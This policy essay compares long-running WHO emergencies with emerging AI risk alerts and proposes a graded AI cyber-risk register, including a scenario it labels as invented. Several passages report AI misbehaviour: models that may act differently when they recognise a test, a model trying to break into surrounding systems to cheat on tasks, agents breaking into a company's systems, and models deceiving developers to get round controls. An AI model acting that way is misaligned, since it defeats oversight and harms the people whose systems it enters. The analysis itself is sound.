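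The lack of a vaccine mattered too. In 2026 there was no licensed vaccine for the Bundibugyo virus, and trials of two candidates designed for it were not due to begin until late November. Congo's previous outbreak, in Kasai in 2025, was small and involved a type of Ebola that had a licensed vaccine. Health workers vaccinated more than 47,500 people, according to allAfrica's *Democratic Republic of the Congo Declares End of 16th Ebola Outbreak* (2025), and the outbreak ended within three months without a PHEIC.

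Many people in the affected area also distrusted the response from the start. Attackers burned two treatment centres within days of the outbreak's announcement, too soon for the emergency's length to be the cause. Öztürk and Aylı link this hostility to decades of conflict and neglect. They cite a survey from the Kivu outbreak in which fewer than one in three residents trusted local authorities, and residents who didn't trust them were less likely to accept vaccination. Past outbreaks may have added to the distrust, but the survey measured trust in local authorities, not in WHO's emergency declarations.

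Competing news is harder to assess. The hantavirus outbreak became public in the same month as the Ebola outbreak, and a war with Iran took place that year. Researchers could check whether Ebola coverage fell on days with other major news and recovered afterwards, which would point to competition rather than fatigue. They would also need search data from after 29 July, when Öztürk and Aylı's figures stop, because the outbreak then had less than a third of the cases it would have by mid-November. The later data would show whether public interest grew with the epidemic, but not how much of that interest was due to WHO's declaration.

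## Rules meant to keep a long emergency informative

Nobody has shown that one WHO declaration weakens the next, but officials can choose rules for long emergencies without that evidence, because they can check whether an alert changes when the danger does. Five rules are in use or under discussion: letting an alert expire unless someone renews it, setting exit criteria in advance, grading alerts by level, moving a lasting risk to a less prominent status, and separating the legal act from the public signal. All five address information loss to some degree, but they do less about habituation and the cry-wolf effect.

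### Expiry unless renewed

An alert with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so someone must regularly decide whether it should continue. American terrorism bulletins and the WHO's temporary recommendations work this way.

For a WHO emergency, however, only the advice expires, so the emergency stays in force if the Director-General does nothing. The same three-month cycle has produced emergencies of very different lengths. The timeline in WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* shows that the second mpox emergency ended after three renewals. The COVID-19 emergency ended after twelve, and the polio emergency is still in force after 46 committee meetings.

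A renewal is informative only if the committee would probably have refused it in safer conditions. Suppose there is a 70% chance before a review that the danger persists. If the committee always renews, a renewal leaves that probability at 70%. If a stricter committee renews in 95% of cases where the danger persists and 30% of cases where it has passed, its renewal raises the probability to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.09), or 88%, and its refusal lowers it to 14%.

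Both committees could meet on the same dates, so a shorter expiry period would not make the first committee's renewals more informative. It would also give people more notices to get used to. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would not have ended the polio emergency in 2026 either, because the committee's votes to continue were unanimous. An expiry date helps most when the people who want to renew have to show that the danger still meets a standard.

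### Exit criteria set in advance

If an authority publishes such a standard, people can infer from a renewal that the danger has not yet fallen below it, which addresses information loss. The standard may also reduce distrust, because critics cannot so easily accuse officials of ending an alert on a convenient date.

Health authorities already use a 42-day countdown to decide when an Ebola outbreak within a country is over. That is twice the 21 days that Ebola can take to cause symptoms, so anyone the last patient infected should have fallen ill by then. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Kenya and Nigeria had begun this countdown by November 2026. Two Congolese provinces had also gone more than 42 days without a case. The international emergency has no such countdown, and its status did not reflect these local improvements.

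A countdown suits a disease that health workers can drive to zero cases in a country, but by January 2023 the committee thought this was highly unlikely for COVID-19, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023). The committee also observed that infection now led to severe disease less often than with earlier variants. A limit on case numbers set by WHO in January 2020 might have kept the emergency going long after a typical case had become less dangerous.

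Whether case counts fall below a limit also depends on how hard countries look for cases. By January 2023, governments were reporting far less COVID-19 data to WHO, so a fall in the count could have reflected less testing. Exit criteria therefore need to include a minimum standard of surveillance. They may also need revising when a vaccine or a new variant changes what a case means, which restores some of the discretion they were supposed to limit.

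### The end of the COVID-19 emergency

Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 without a numerical criterion. When the committee considered ending it in January, countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. Members discussed whether the emergency was needed "to maintain global attention to COVID-19". They advised keeping it, but asked WHO to propose other ways of holding that attention after the emergency ended.

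By May, deaths and hospital admissions were falling and most people had some immunity. The committee checked the three criteria for an emergency and found that the virus was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event", although it would keep circulating and evolving (WHO, 2023). WHO still rated the global risk as high.

Salim Abdool Karim, a South African epidemiologist, told Scientific American that there were no fixed rules for when such an emergency was over. He thought the world was still in a pandemic, though at a stage without large numbers of deaths or severe pressure on hospitals. He still supported ending the emergency because he thought waiting longer would have undermined the designation. Lawrence Gostin agreed that it was time, telling Healio (2023) that "all emergencies must come to an end."

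Nobody measured whether a longer emergency would have made governments take the next one less seriously, but part of Abdool Karim's case does not depend on that. The virus was going to stay, so an emergency that lasted as long as the virus would have been permanent, and people could not have used it to judge the current danger. This is a reason not to wait for the virus to disappear before ending the emergency, but it does not show that May was a better month to end it than March or July.

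People were also taking fewer precautions, even though the emergency was still in force. In January the committee acknowledged that pandemic fatigue and a lower sense of risk had "drastically reduced" the use of masks and distancing. The length of the emergency may not have been the cause, since vaccines and milder illness gave people other reasons to stop.

One objection to ending any alert is that people may take it as an all-clear. Cheng and Keaten (2023), in *WHO downgrades COVID-19 pandemic, says it's no longer global emergency*, described WHO's decision to lift the emergency as "a symbolic end" to the pandemic. Yet about three in ten older adults in lower-income countries had not received two vaccine doses, according to Seth Berkley, head of the vaccine alliance Gavi, in CIDRAP's *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency, warns continued health threat*. Kate O'Brien, WHO's immunisation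 director, told reporters that "the vaccine effort does not end here", as Okoth reported for the news site SciDev.Net.

Many people had already dropped their precautions, so the announcement could not make the public much less careful. The greater risk was probably that governments and donors would treat it as permission to cut budgets. To test this, researchers would have to compare spending on COVID-19 before and after May 2023 with spending on other diseases.

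### Graded levels

An alert with several levels lets an authority show that a danger has grown or shrunk without ending the alert. Victoria Fan and three co-authors proposed a graded scale for epidemics in *The When is Less Important than the What*, a *Lancet* article republished in 2023 by the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They argued that WHO's emergency status gives people only two options, to ignore an outbreak or to panic. Their scale would reflect how a disease spreads, how urgently countries need to respond and how uncertain the early evidence is. Each level could trigger a particular response from governments or release emergency finance.

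Fan and her co-authors took as a model the Saffir–Simpson scale, which sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed. Forecasters move a storm up or down the scale as they take new measurements. Epidemics are harder to grade, as WHO's experts had warned before H1N1, because early figures on severity are unreliable and severity differs between countries. A single number can mislead for hurricanes too, since wind speed does not show how much flooding a slow storm will cause.

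WHO already publishes a graded risk assessment with many of its decisions. Two of these assessments show that emergency status is a poor measure of severity. In May 2023 WHO rated the global risk from COVID-19 as high and ended the emergency. In May 2026 it declared an emergency over Ebola, although it rated the risk as high only in the affected countries and the region, and low globally. Both decisions can be right under the Regulations, because a new and alarming outbreak may need international action before it threatens most of the world.

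The rules have included a higher level, the pandemic emergency, since September 2025, but it does not solve this. Tedros called it "the new and highest classification" (WHO, 2026), but decided in May 2026 that Ebola did not reach it. He reached the same conclusion after the August review, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). The level had not changed by mid-November, when Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases. Because a pandemic emergency requires wide spread in several countries, or a high risk of it, an epidemic can become catastrophic within one country without ever reaching that level.

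Some people also missed the change to the scale. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* correctly described the Ebola status as WHO's second-highest alert, but Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) called it the highest. A new level above it had lowered the status's rank without changing its legal definition.

Another objection is that levels drift upward because officials find it easier to raise them than to lower them, as with the US terrorism scale. WHO's internal scale for its own emergency work may be open to the same pressure. In May 2023, WHO was handling 56 graded emergencies besides polio, 14 of them at the top grade, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*. A quarter is a large share for a top grade, but a single count cannot show drift, because 2023 may have been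 a bad year.

So far, the pandemic emergency category has not drifted, since WHO has declined to use it for either polio or Ebola, but it has existed for little more than a year. WHO could limit drift by publishing the conditions for lowering each level as well as for raising it.

The new level also doesn't suit long emergencies, because it sits above an international emergency, and polio and the last months of COVID-19 needed a level below one. *Public health round-up* (2023), in WHO's own bulletin, reported that COVID-19 and mpox had been "downgraded", but the Regulations contained no lower grade of emergency, and the nearest thing to one was standing recommendations.

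### Moving a lasting risk to a quieter status

Standing recommendations address information loss because WHO can keep advising countries about a lasting risk while reserving emergency status for unusual events. They should also reduce habituation, since WHO can extend the advice once a year instead of four times. Mpox is the best test, because WHO moved it to standing recommendations and then had to declare a second emergency.

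| Date | Decision on mpox |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2022 | WHO declares the first emergency |
| 11 May 2023 | WHO ends it |
| 21 August 2023 | WHO issues standing recommendations |
| 13 August 2024 | Africa CDC declares a continental emergency |
| 14 August 2024 | WHO declares the second international emergency |
| 4 September 2025 | Africa CDC announces that it is keeping its emergency |
| 5 September 2025 | WHO ends the second international emergency |
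| 22 January 2026 | Africa CDC ends the continental emergency |

When WHO ended the first mpox emergency, reported cases over the previous three months were 90% lower than in the three months before that. Nicola Low, vice-chair of the emergency committee, said the epidemic had followed one large curve that peaked in July and August 2022, and acknowledged uncertainty about "the probability of a large resurgence". In August 2023 Preben Aavitsland, chair of the committee that drafted the longer-term advice, wrote in WHO (2023) that the advice could guide countries through an "elimination phase". WHO declared mpox an international emergency again a year later.

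The case that WHO ended the first mpox emergency too soon rests mainly on Africa. On the day it ended the emergency, WHO said that reporting from African countries was too incomplete to show a trend on the continent, which is where the next emergency began. In 2024 African countries reported 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths, more than five times the cases and twice the deaths of the same period in 2023, according to Africa CDC's *Lifting of Mpox As a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security (Phecs)* (2026).

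But the second emergency involved a newly emerged branch of the virus, clade 1b, while the worldwide outbreak of 2022 had involved a different one. Tedros said that clade 1b's rapid spread was one of his main reasons for calling the committee in 2024, according to VaccineNation (2024). A longer first emergency probably would not have protected Congo, because the 2022 declaration had not much improved access to vaccines and tests in African countries, VaccineNation reported.

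Ending the first emergency also made it possible to announce a second. If WHO had kept the 2022 emergency going, the committee would have renewed it about eight times by August 2024. The arrival of clade 1b would then have led to another renewal, and anyone who followed only the status would have seen no change. Instead, governments could see clearly from the new declaration that the situation had worsened.

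The record therefore supports ending the first emergency more than keeping it, but the response afterwards was slow. African ministers held an emergency meeting on mpox in Kinshasa in April 2024, four months before either organisation declared an emergency. WHO's standing recommendations gave countries advice but lacked criteria for considering another declaration. WHO could have set these when it ended the first emergency, using signs such as a doubling of deaths in a year or the spread of a new branch of the virus across a border. Either could have prompted an earlier review.

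Standing recommendations can also lapse just when countries need them. WHO had issued those for mpox with a one-year term, which was due to end a week after the second declaration. Tedros extended them, and they then ran alongside the temporary recommendations for the new emergency.

The second ending has gone better so far, with no third emergency as of May 2026. In remarks published by WHO (2025), Tedros cited sustained declines in mpox in Congo, Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda, a better understanding of how the virus spread, and stronger response capacity in the worst-affected countries. He kept the standing recommendations in force until August 2026. In May 2026, 32 countries reported 1,142 confirmed cases and three deaths between them, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, external situation report 67* (2026).

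### Two emergencies for one outbreak

For four and a half months after September 2025, mpox was an emergency for Africa but not for the world. Having separate alerts could be useful because together they would work like a graded scale based on geography. A health minister in Kenya, where cases were rising, had more reason for alarm than one in Japan, and the two alerts could reflect that difference.

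This works only if the two organisations use their alerts to measure the same thing. Africa CDC said the decline in cases was not yet stable enough, but its advisers also wanted to keep the emergency to preserve political will, raise money and keep countries on high alert (Africa CDC, 2025). CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* listed reduced international support among Africa CDC's concerns. These are practical reasons to continue an emergency, but they would apply to almost any underfunded disease. An outsider could not tell how much the continued emergency reflected the danger and how much the need for money.

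So far the two organisations have differed more over when to end emergencies than when to declare them. They declared their mpox emergencies a day apart in 2024 and their Ebola emergencies a day apart in 2026, so each second declaration gave people little new information. It may still have helped African governments to act together. Africa CDC's head, Jean Kaseya, consulted Tedros before the Ebola declaration, according to the agency's *Ebola Response* (2026). In June the two organisations launched a joint plan and asked for $518 million (WHO, 2026). A shared plan limits the practical harm from separate alerts because countries do not have to choose between two sets of instructions.

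Their public messages about Ebola have been harder to reconcile. In late August WHO's committee expressed grave concern about the epidemic's rapid growth. Three weeks later Africa CDC's advisory group, which Abdool Karim chairs, supported "cautious optimism" while keeping the continental emergency, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* (2026). Conditions may have improved in some places between the two reviews. But both emergencies stayed in force, so people had to read the reports to learn whether the epidemic was getting better or worse.

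### Separating the legal act from the public signal

WHO could record routine extensions of its advice in a register for governments and save press announcements for real changes in the danger. The public would then see fewer repeated notices, which should slow habituation, and each notice would carry more information.

WHO has already separated some legal effects from the emergency status. In January 2023 the COVID-19 committee asked what would happen to vaccines and tests that relied on Emergency Use Listing if the emergency ended. By May WHO staff had an answer: Tedros would continue the procedure, so listed products would stay available. He made a similar decision for mpox in 2025. Both decisions removed a legal reason for extending an emergency.

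The temporary recommendations for COVID-19 also remained valid after the emergency ended, until 4 August 2023. The experts who were to advise on their replacement first met on 27 July, only eight days before they expired, according to WHO's *Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for COVID-19* (2023).

WHO's regular outbreak notices nearly meet this rule's requirement for a separate public signal. Its November notice on Ebola reported a slight decline in some areas, continuing transmission in 48 of the 68 affected health zones, and 720 deaths in three weeks. It also mentioned that the emergency was still in force, but a reader would have learned much more from the numbers.

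The separation is hard to maintain because other organisations attach their own consequences to the status WHO announces. Some H1N1 vaccine contracts took effect when WHO announced phase 6. Africa CDC's statute gives it a particular duty to coordinate the response when WHO declares an international emergency (Africa CDC, 2026). WHO cannot make its declaration purely a public signal while it also triggers contracts and legal duties, and WHO may not know about all of them.

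Less publicity could also mean less scrutiny. News reports that WHO has again extended Pakistan's travel restrictions give people an occasion to ask whether the restrictions are still justified, even if the reports teach readers little about polio. If WHO only recorded the extensions in a register, travellers would face the same rules and fewer people would question them. Extensions made without publicity therefore need a safeguard, such as a published reason for each one and a fixed date for review by someone outside the committee.

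## AI alerts that could stay active for years

No organisation has the power to declare an international AI emergency. By late November 2026, only parts of a system for doing so existed: ratings that developers give their own models, legal duties to report some incidents, and a hotline that the United States and China had agreed to set up. The ratings are the most likely to stay in force for years, because they describe what a model can do, and a released model rarely becomes less capable.

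### What existed by late 2026

OpenAI rates its models under safety rules called the Preparedness Framework. It has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025. On 1 September 2026 it gave its first rating at the next level up, "Critical", to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. Anthropic, a rival developer, has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

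On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this evidence to the company's work on stronger safeguards. The Critical rating in September confirmed the first notice. Each of the three worked as a change alert because it gave readers new information.

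On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, and rated it Critical as well, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor was rated High. If every later flagship model is also rated Critical, readers will learn almost nothing from the rating about how one model differs from the last.

Developers have voluntarily disclosed more than the law requires. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Both laws usually require a developer to report an incident only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), SB 53 requires a report only if death, injury or property damage follows. But it does require a report if a model deceives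 its developer to get round controls, even if nobody is hurt.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to estimate when they might build a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, so that authorities can prepare.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the White House accord on AI does not require companies to report to regulators either. A presidential task force is working on ways to report incidents but cannot enforce them.

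This gap also affects the hotline. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Lee and Hedlin point out that in both countries, leading companies do not give their government the information it would need to pass on.

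If the hotline works, it will carry change alerts between two governments. It is unlikely to have the problems of a permanent public alert, but the public may never hear about the warnings.

### Proposals for an international AI emergency

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and international contributors, names WHO's IHR Emergency Committee as a model for responding to extreme AI risks. Governments acting together might suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze flows of money. An AI body with only WHO's powers could recommend shutting down a model but not order it.

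The World Internet Conference also suggests agreeing on categories of AI risk, modeled on the international scale for nuclear accidents. A grade for a past accident never has to end, which avoids the problem of a long alert. But the grade does not show whether the danger is still present a year later.

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Stolen model weights, help with a weapon of mass destruction or a developer's loss of control over a model would qualify immediately, even if no one had been harmed. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. In a related post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue that thresholds can identify the incidents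 that need cross-border coordination. None of the eight criteria determines when a response should end.

It is also unclear who would apply such criteria. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian aid worker asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. Twenty-two states proposed an international monitoring body in September 2026 and asked governments to tell one another about major incidents, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Neither the United States nor China had signed. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, but was open to other forms so that nobody would reject it just for being part of the UN.

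Governments may not agree on such a body until something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examine how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Among other steps, they recommend preparing agreements in advance that governments could adapt to the crisis and amend later. Negotiators could write exit criteria into such an agreement before the crisis, when nobody yet has a stake in keeping a particular alert going.

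### Outbreaks recede, but capabilities usually do not

An alert that turns on when any available AI model reaches a fixed level of capability will probably never turn off. Most epidemics eventually shrink, even without a perfect response, because people become immune or stop passing on the infection, but an AI model does not become less capable with use. Its developer can withdraw it, but by then a rival may have built something similar.

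Some AI harms also lack a clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to undermine the user's independent judgement or action, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

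These harms occur every week and in many countries, so they always meet any test based on international spread. Gomez and colleagues point out that a permanent alert would become meaningless. But an authority that never issued one would overlook a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

The comparison with health is less bleak for cybersecurity, because the Critical rating depends partly on how well other people defend their systems. A model meets the first condition only if it can break into many well-defended systems through unknown flaws. Once defenders find and fix a flaw, the model can no longer use it against an updated system.

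OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, CNA reported. The researchers also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If defenders fixed such flaws faster than models found new ones, a model that was Critical in 2026 might not qualify as Critical in 2029, even though it had not changed.

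OpenAI's September announcement gave no conditions for withdrawing the rating. Fixes protect only the computers whose owners install them, and programmers keep adding flaws with new code. Still, the fixes are a reason to test old models again instead of assuming that a rating has to be permanent.

### The argument that safeguards can end an alert

A model with a dangerous capability may not pose a high risk if its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, limits who may use it and stops suspicious activity. OpenAI made this argument when it announced that it had rated Astra Critical, saying that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. If this argument is right, an alert about risk could end while the capability rating stayed in force.

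Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's tests of whether models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks in which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

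Business Today's *An AI model that can hack* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted limits 99.93% of the time in a similar test, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. Over the same period, its rating rose from High to Critical.

All of these figures come from OpenAI. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰) if nothing else stood in the way. OpenAI uses other protections, including software that checks requests and stricter rules for high-risk accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

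A developer's safeguards also work only on models it controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without monitoring, and another company might release an equally capable model with weaker protections. Good safeguards can therefore justify ending an alert about one company's model, but not an alert about cyberattacks in general.

OpenAI's pauses show that emergency measures can end while a capability remains. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when it had new security requirements in place. The Insider reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September after further incidents, and resumed in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet. Each pause had a goal the company could meet,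 whereas a rating based only on capability has no comparable end point.

### Who issues the alert and who receives it

An AI developer has a more direct financial interest in its risk ratings than critics alleged WHO's advisers had in the 2009 declaration, because it sells the models it rates. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating as it released the model to selected customers, and buyers of security tools may well see such a rating as proof of quality.

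But a high rating can also slow a company down. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, so a company in a hurry has a reason to rate its models too low. Outsiders cannot tell from the rating which motive was stronger.

They could check by testing the same models themselves, but testing takes money. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US government centre for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer also sees most dangerous events first and has the least reason to report them. An independent panel would therefore need a legal right to the company's records.

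If defenders fix the flaws and no disaster follows, some people will see this as further evidence that the company exaggerated the danger to advertise its product. Unlike health authorities, AI developers can demonstrate the danger safely. They can have the model, with its safeguards removed, attack an unrepaired copy of a system, and then publish the result. This would prove that an attack was possible, but not that anyone would have attempted it.

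A capability rating is also easy to mistake for a risk rating. *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which Thailand's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT) published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described Critical as the highest cybersecurity risk level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) likewise described Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI had rated the model's capability, and argued that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. People misread WHO's pandemic phases in a similar way in 2009.

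ThaiCERT wrote for technology organisations and security staff, who can act on a warning by fixing systems and watching for intrusions. Most people can do little except install updates, which they should do anyway. If officials send the public every warning meant for specialists, people will receive a stream of alarms with no instructions, as Americans did with the colour-coded terrorism scale. It would be better to send technical notices to operators and alert the public only when there is something specific to do.

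Ordinary users may see a different kind of alert much more often. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task because the model may be doing something unauthorised, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before it continues. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If nearly every pause is unnecessary, users may start approving them without looking, as many students did with app permissions. These prompts are much closer to the conditions of the habituation experiments than a quarterly announcement is.

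### Repeated warnings and public concern

On 14 September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and companies about "unprecedented risks" from AI, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). The same week, Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety". President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", as Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reported.

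VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November, after Meta's head of AI published an essay on the danger of losing control, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need before acting.

Her question does not show that lawmakers have grown tired of warnings. Some may have paid attention and disagreed, and others may fear that regulation would help China. Polls of general concern about AI could not show which explanation is right, because concern also depends on jobs, scandals and people's own experience with the technology.

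An experiment could help separate habituation from the cry-wolf effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to see one, three or six warnings, tell some groups that those warnings had been accurate and others that they had been false, and then measure how people respond to a new one.

### How informative an AI alert could be

Suppose that an authority reviews the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks every three months. It issues an alert in 80% of the quarters when serious danger is present and in 10% of those when it is not. If danger is present in 5% of quarters, Bayes' rule gives:

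P(danger given alert) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 = 30%

The table compares this with a lower false alarm rate and with a much more dangerous world. The hit rate stays at 80%.

| Quarters with danger | False alarm rate | Quarters with an alert | Chance of danger when the alert is on | Chance of danger when it is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 13.5% | 30% | 1.2% |
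| 5% | 2% | 5.9% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 73% | 99% | 67% |

In the first case, the authority would issue five or six alerts in ten years, and only one or two would be true. People would have very little evidence to judge it by, and an unlucky run of early false alarms could ruin its reputation. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would make about two-thirds of the alerts true.

However, an authority that uses a stricter standard usually misses more real dangers. If the hit rate also fell to 50%, about 57% of alerts would be true, but the authority would miss half the dangerous quarters.

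In the last case, the original alert is on 73% of the time. When it is on, it raises the estimated chance of danger only from 90% to 99%. Its absence is more informative because it lowers the estimate to 67%, but that is still far too high for anyone to relax. Suppose a hospital should run extra security checks whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%. If danger is present in 5% of quarters, the hospital should run them only after an alert. If danger is present in 90% of quarters, it should run them all the time, whether or not the alert is on.

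The authority could make the alert useful again by treating serious danger as the normal state and issuing an alert only when the danger became much worse. If the danger worsened that much in 10% of quarters, and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, an alert would raise the estimated chance of a worsening from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The gain would be smaller if a worsening were harder to detect than the danger itself, which it might be.

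### A standing status with change alerts

Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for continuing AI harms. They point out that banks expect some fraud and respond when losses rise above a set tolerance. For AI, they would first agree on common categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then set the levels that trigger a response. The order matters because nobody can recognise an abnormal rise without knowing the usual level of harm.

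An alert for AI-assisted cyberattacks could use this approach. A public register would list the dangerous capabilities of available models and give the current risk as normal, raised or severe. The capability entries might stay for years. The authority would send a notice only when the risk level changed. Each notice would include instructions for operators, and a short public version if the public needed to act.

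The level would rise to raised if a model with dangerous capabilities became available before outsiders had tested its safeguards. It would rise to severe if such a model were beyond anyone's control or had caused a major attack. It would also rise by one step if serious intrusions increased by more than 25% in a quarter. It would return to normal only after two quarterly reviews in a row found that:

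- either independent testers had confirmed the safeguards on every such model, or operators had fixed at least 90% of the serious flaws that the models were known to exploit;
- serious intrusions had not risen by more than 25% since the previous quarter;
- at least 80% of operators had sent in their data.

The last condition prevents poor reporting from looking like an improvement. A panel without financial ties to developers would carry out the reviews and publish its reasons within two weeks, along with a record of which earlier alerts had proved justified. If the panel missed a review, the register would show that the level was out of date. Otherwise readers could not tell whether the level was unchanged because the danger was steady or because staff were absent, as happened with the US terrorism website in 2026.

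### Three invented years

The events and figures in this table are invented. They cover 12 quarters, starting when the first model with the dangerous capability becomes available.

| Quarter | What happens | Risk level | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer releases the model before outsiders have tested its safeguards | Raised | Up |
| 2 | Testers find gaps, and the developer starts to close them | Raised | None |
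| 3 | Testers confirm the safeguards, and the first review meets the exit criteria | Raised | None |
| 4 | A second review meets the criteria | Normal | Down |
| 5 | A rival releases a similar model with tested safeguards | Normal | None |
| 6 | Someone publishes the weights of a third model, which anyone can run without safeguards | Severe | Up |
| 7 | Operators have fixed 60% of the known flaws, and no major attack has occurred | Severe | None |
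| 8 | Operators have fixed 85% | Severe | None |
| 9 | Operators have fixed 92%, and the first review meets the criteria | Severe | None |
| 10 | A second review meets the criteria, although serious intrusions have risen by 15% | Normal | Down |
| 11 | Serious intrusions rise by another 15% | Normal | None |
| 12 | Attackers use a stolen model to cut off a region's electricity | Severe | Up |

An alert based only on capability would have turned on in the first quarter and stayed on for three years. It would not have changed between quarters 5 and 6, when the danger increased sharply. With the two-part design, operators received five notices, each reporting a change.

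The exit criteria also worked as intended after quarter 6. Nobody could withdraw the published weights, so a rule based on safeguards alone would have kept the level at severe permanently. But operators could still reduce the danger by fixing their systems, and the authority could take this into account.

### Where the design still fails

The worst failure comes in quarter 12, when the authority sends its notice after the lights have gone out. The developer had known about the theft for months without reporting it. As Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53, the law would not have required the developer to report the theft alone before it caused harm. No set of alert levels would fix this, because the panel can judge only the information it receives.

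The authority also missed the gradual rise in intrusions. Two increases of 15% compound to about 32%, but neither exceeded the 25% limit for a single quarter. If the panel had compared each quarter with a fixed baseline from quarter 9, it would have sent a warning in quarter 11.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If intrusions grew by 5% a quarter just because more computers were in use, they would pass the limit in the fifth quarter and stay above it, which would bring back the permanent alert. The panel would have to revise the baseline from time to time, and critics could then accuse the panel of hiding a real increase.

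Operators might also misread the notice in quarter 10 as an all-clear. The dangerous model was still available, and up to 10% of the flaws remained open. A small water company that had put off its repairs might decide it no longer needed to make them. The authority could warn against this in the notice, but the end of the COVID-19 emergency suggests that such warnings are easy to overlook.

The quiet months after quarter 6 would lead to a different argument. The panel could point to the repairs and demonstrate the attack on an unrepaired system, but it could not prove how many attacks the repairs had prevented. People who thought the September 2026 warnings were a hoax would probably see quarter 7 as more evidence of one. If the panel then hesitated before its next warning, the dispute would have weakened the alert system even though the earlier alert was justified.

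The design would also be hard to transfer to biology. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines take months or years to develop and deliver, and they protect against particular diseases. If someone published the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the risk level might stay at severe for a decade. The authority could still send notices when the danger grew or shrank, but the severe status would stay in place for as long as the polio emergency has.
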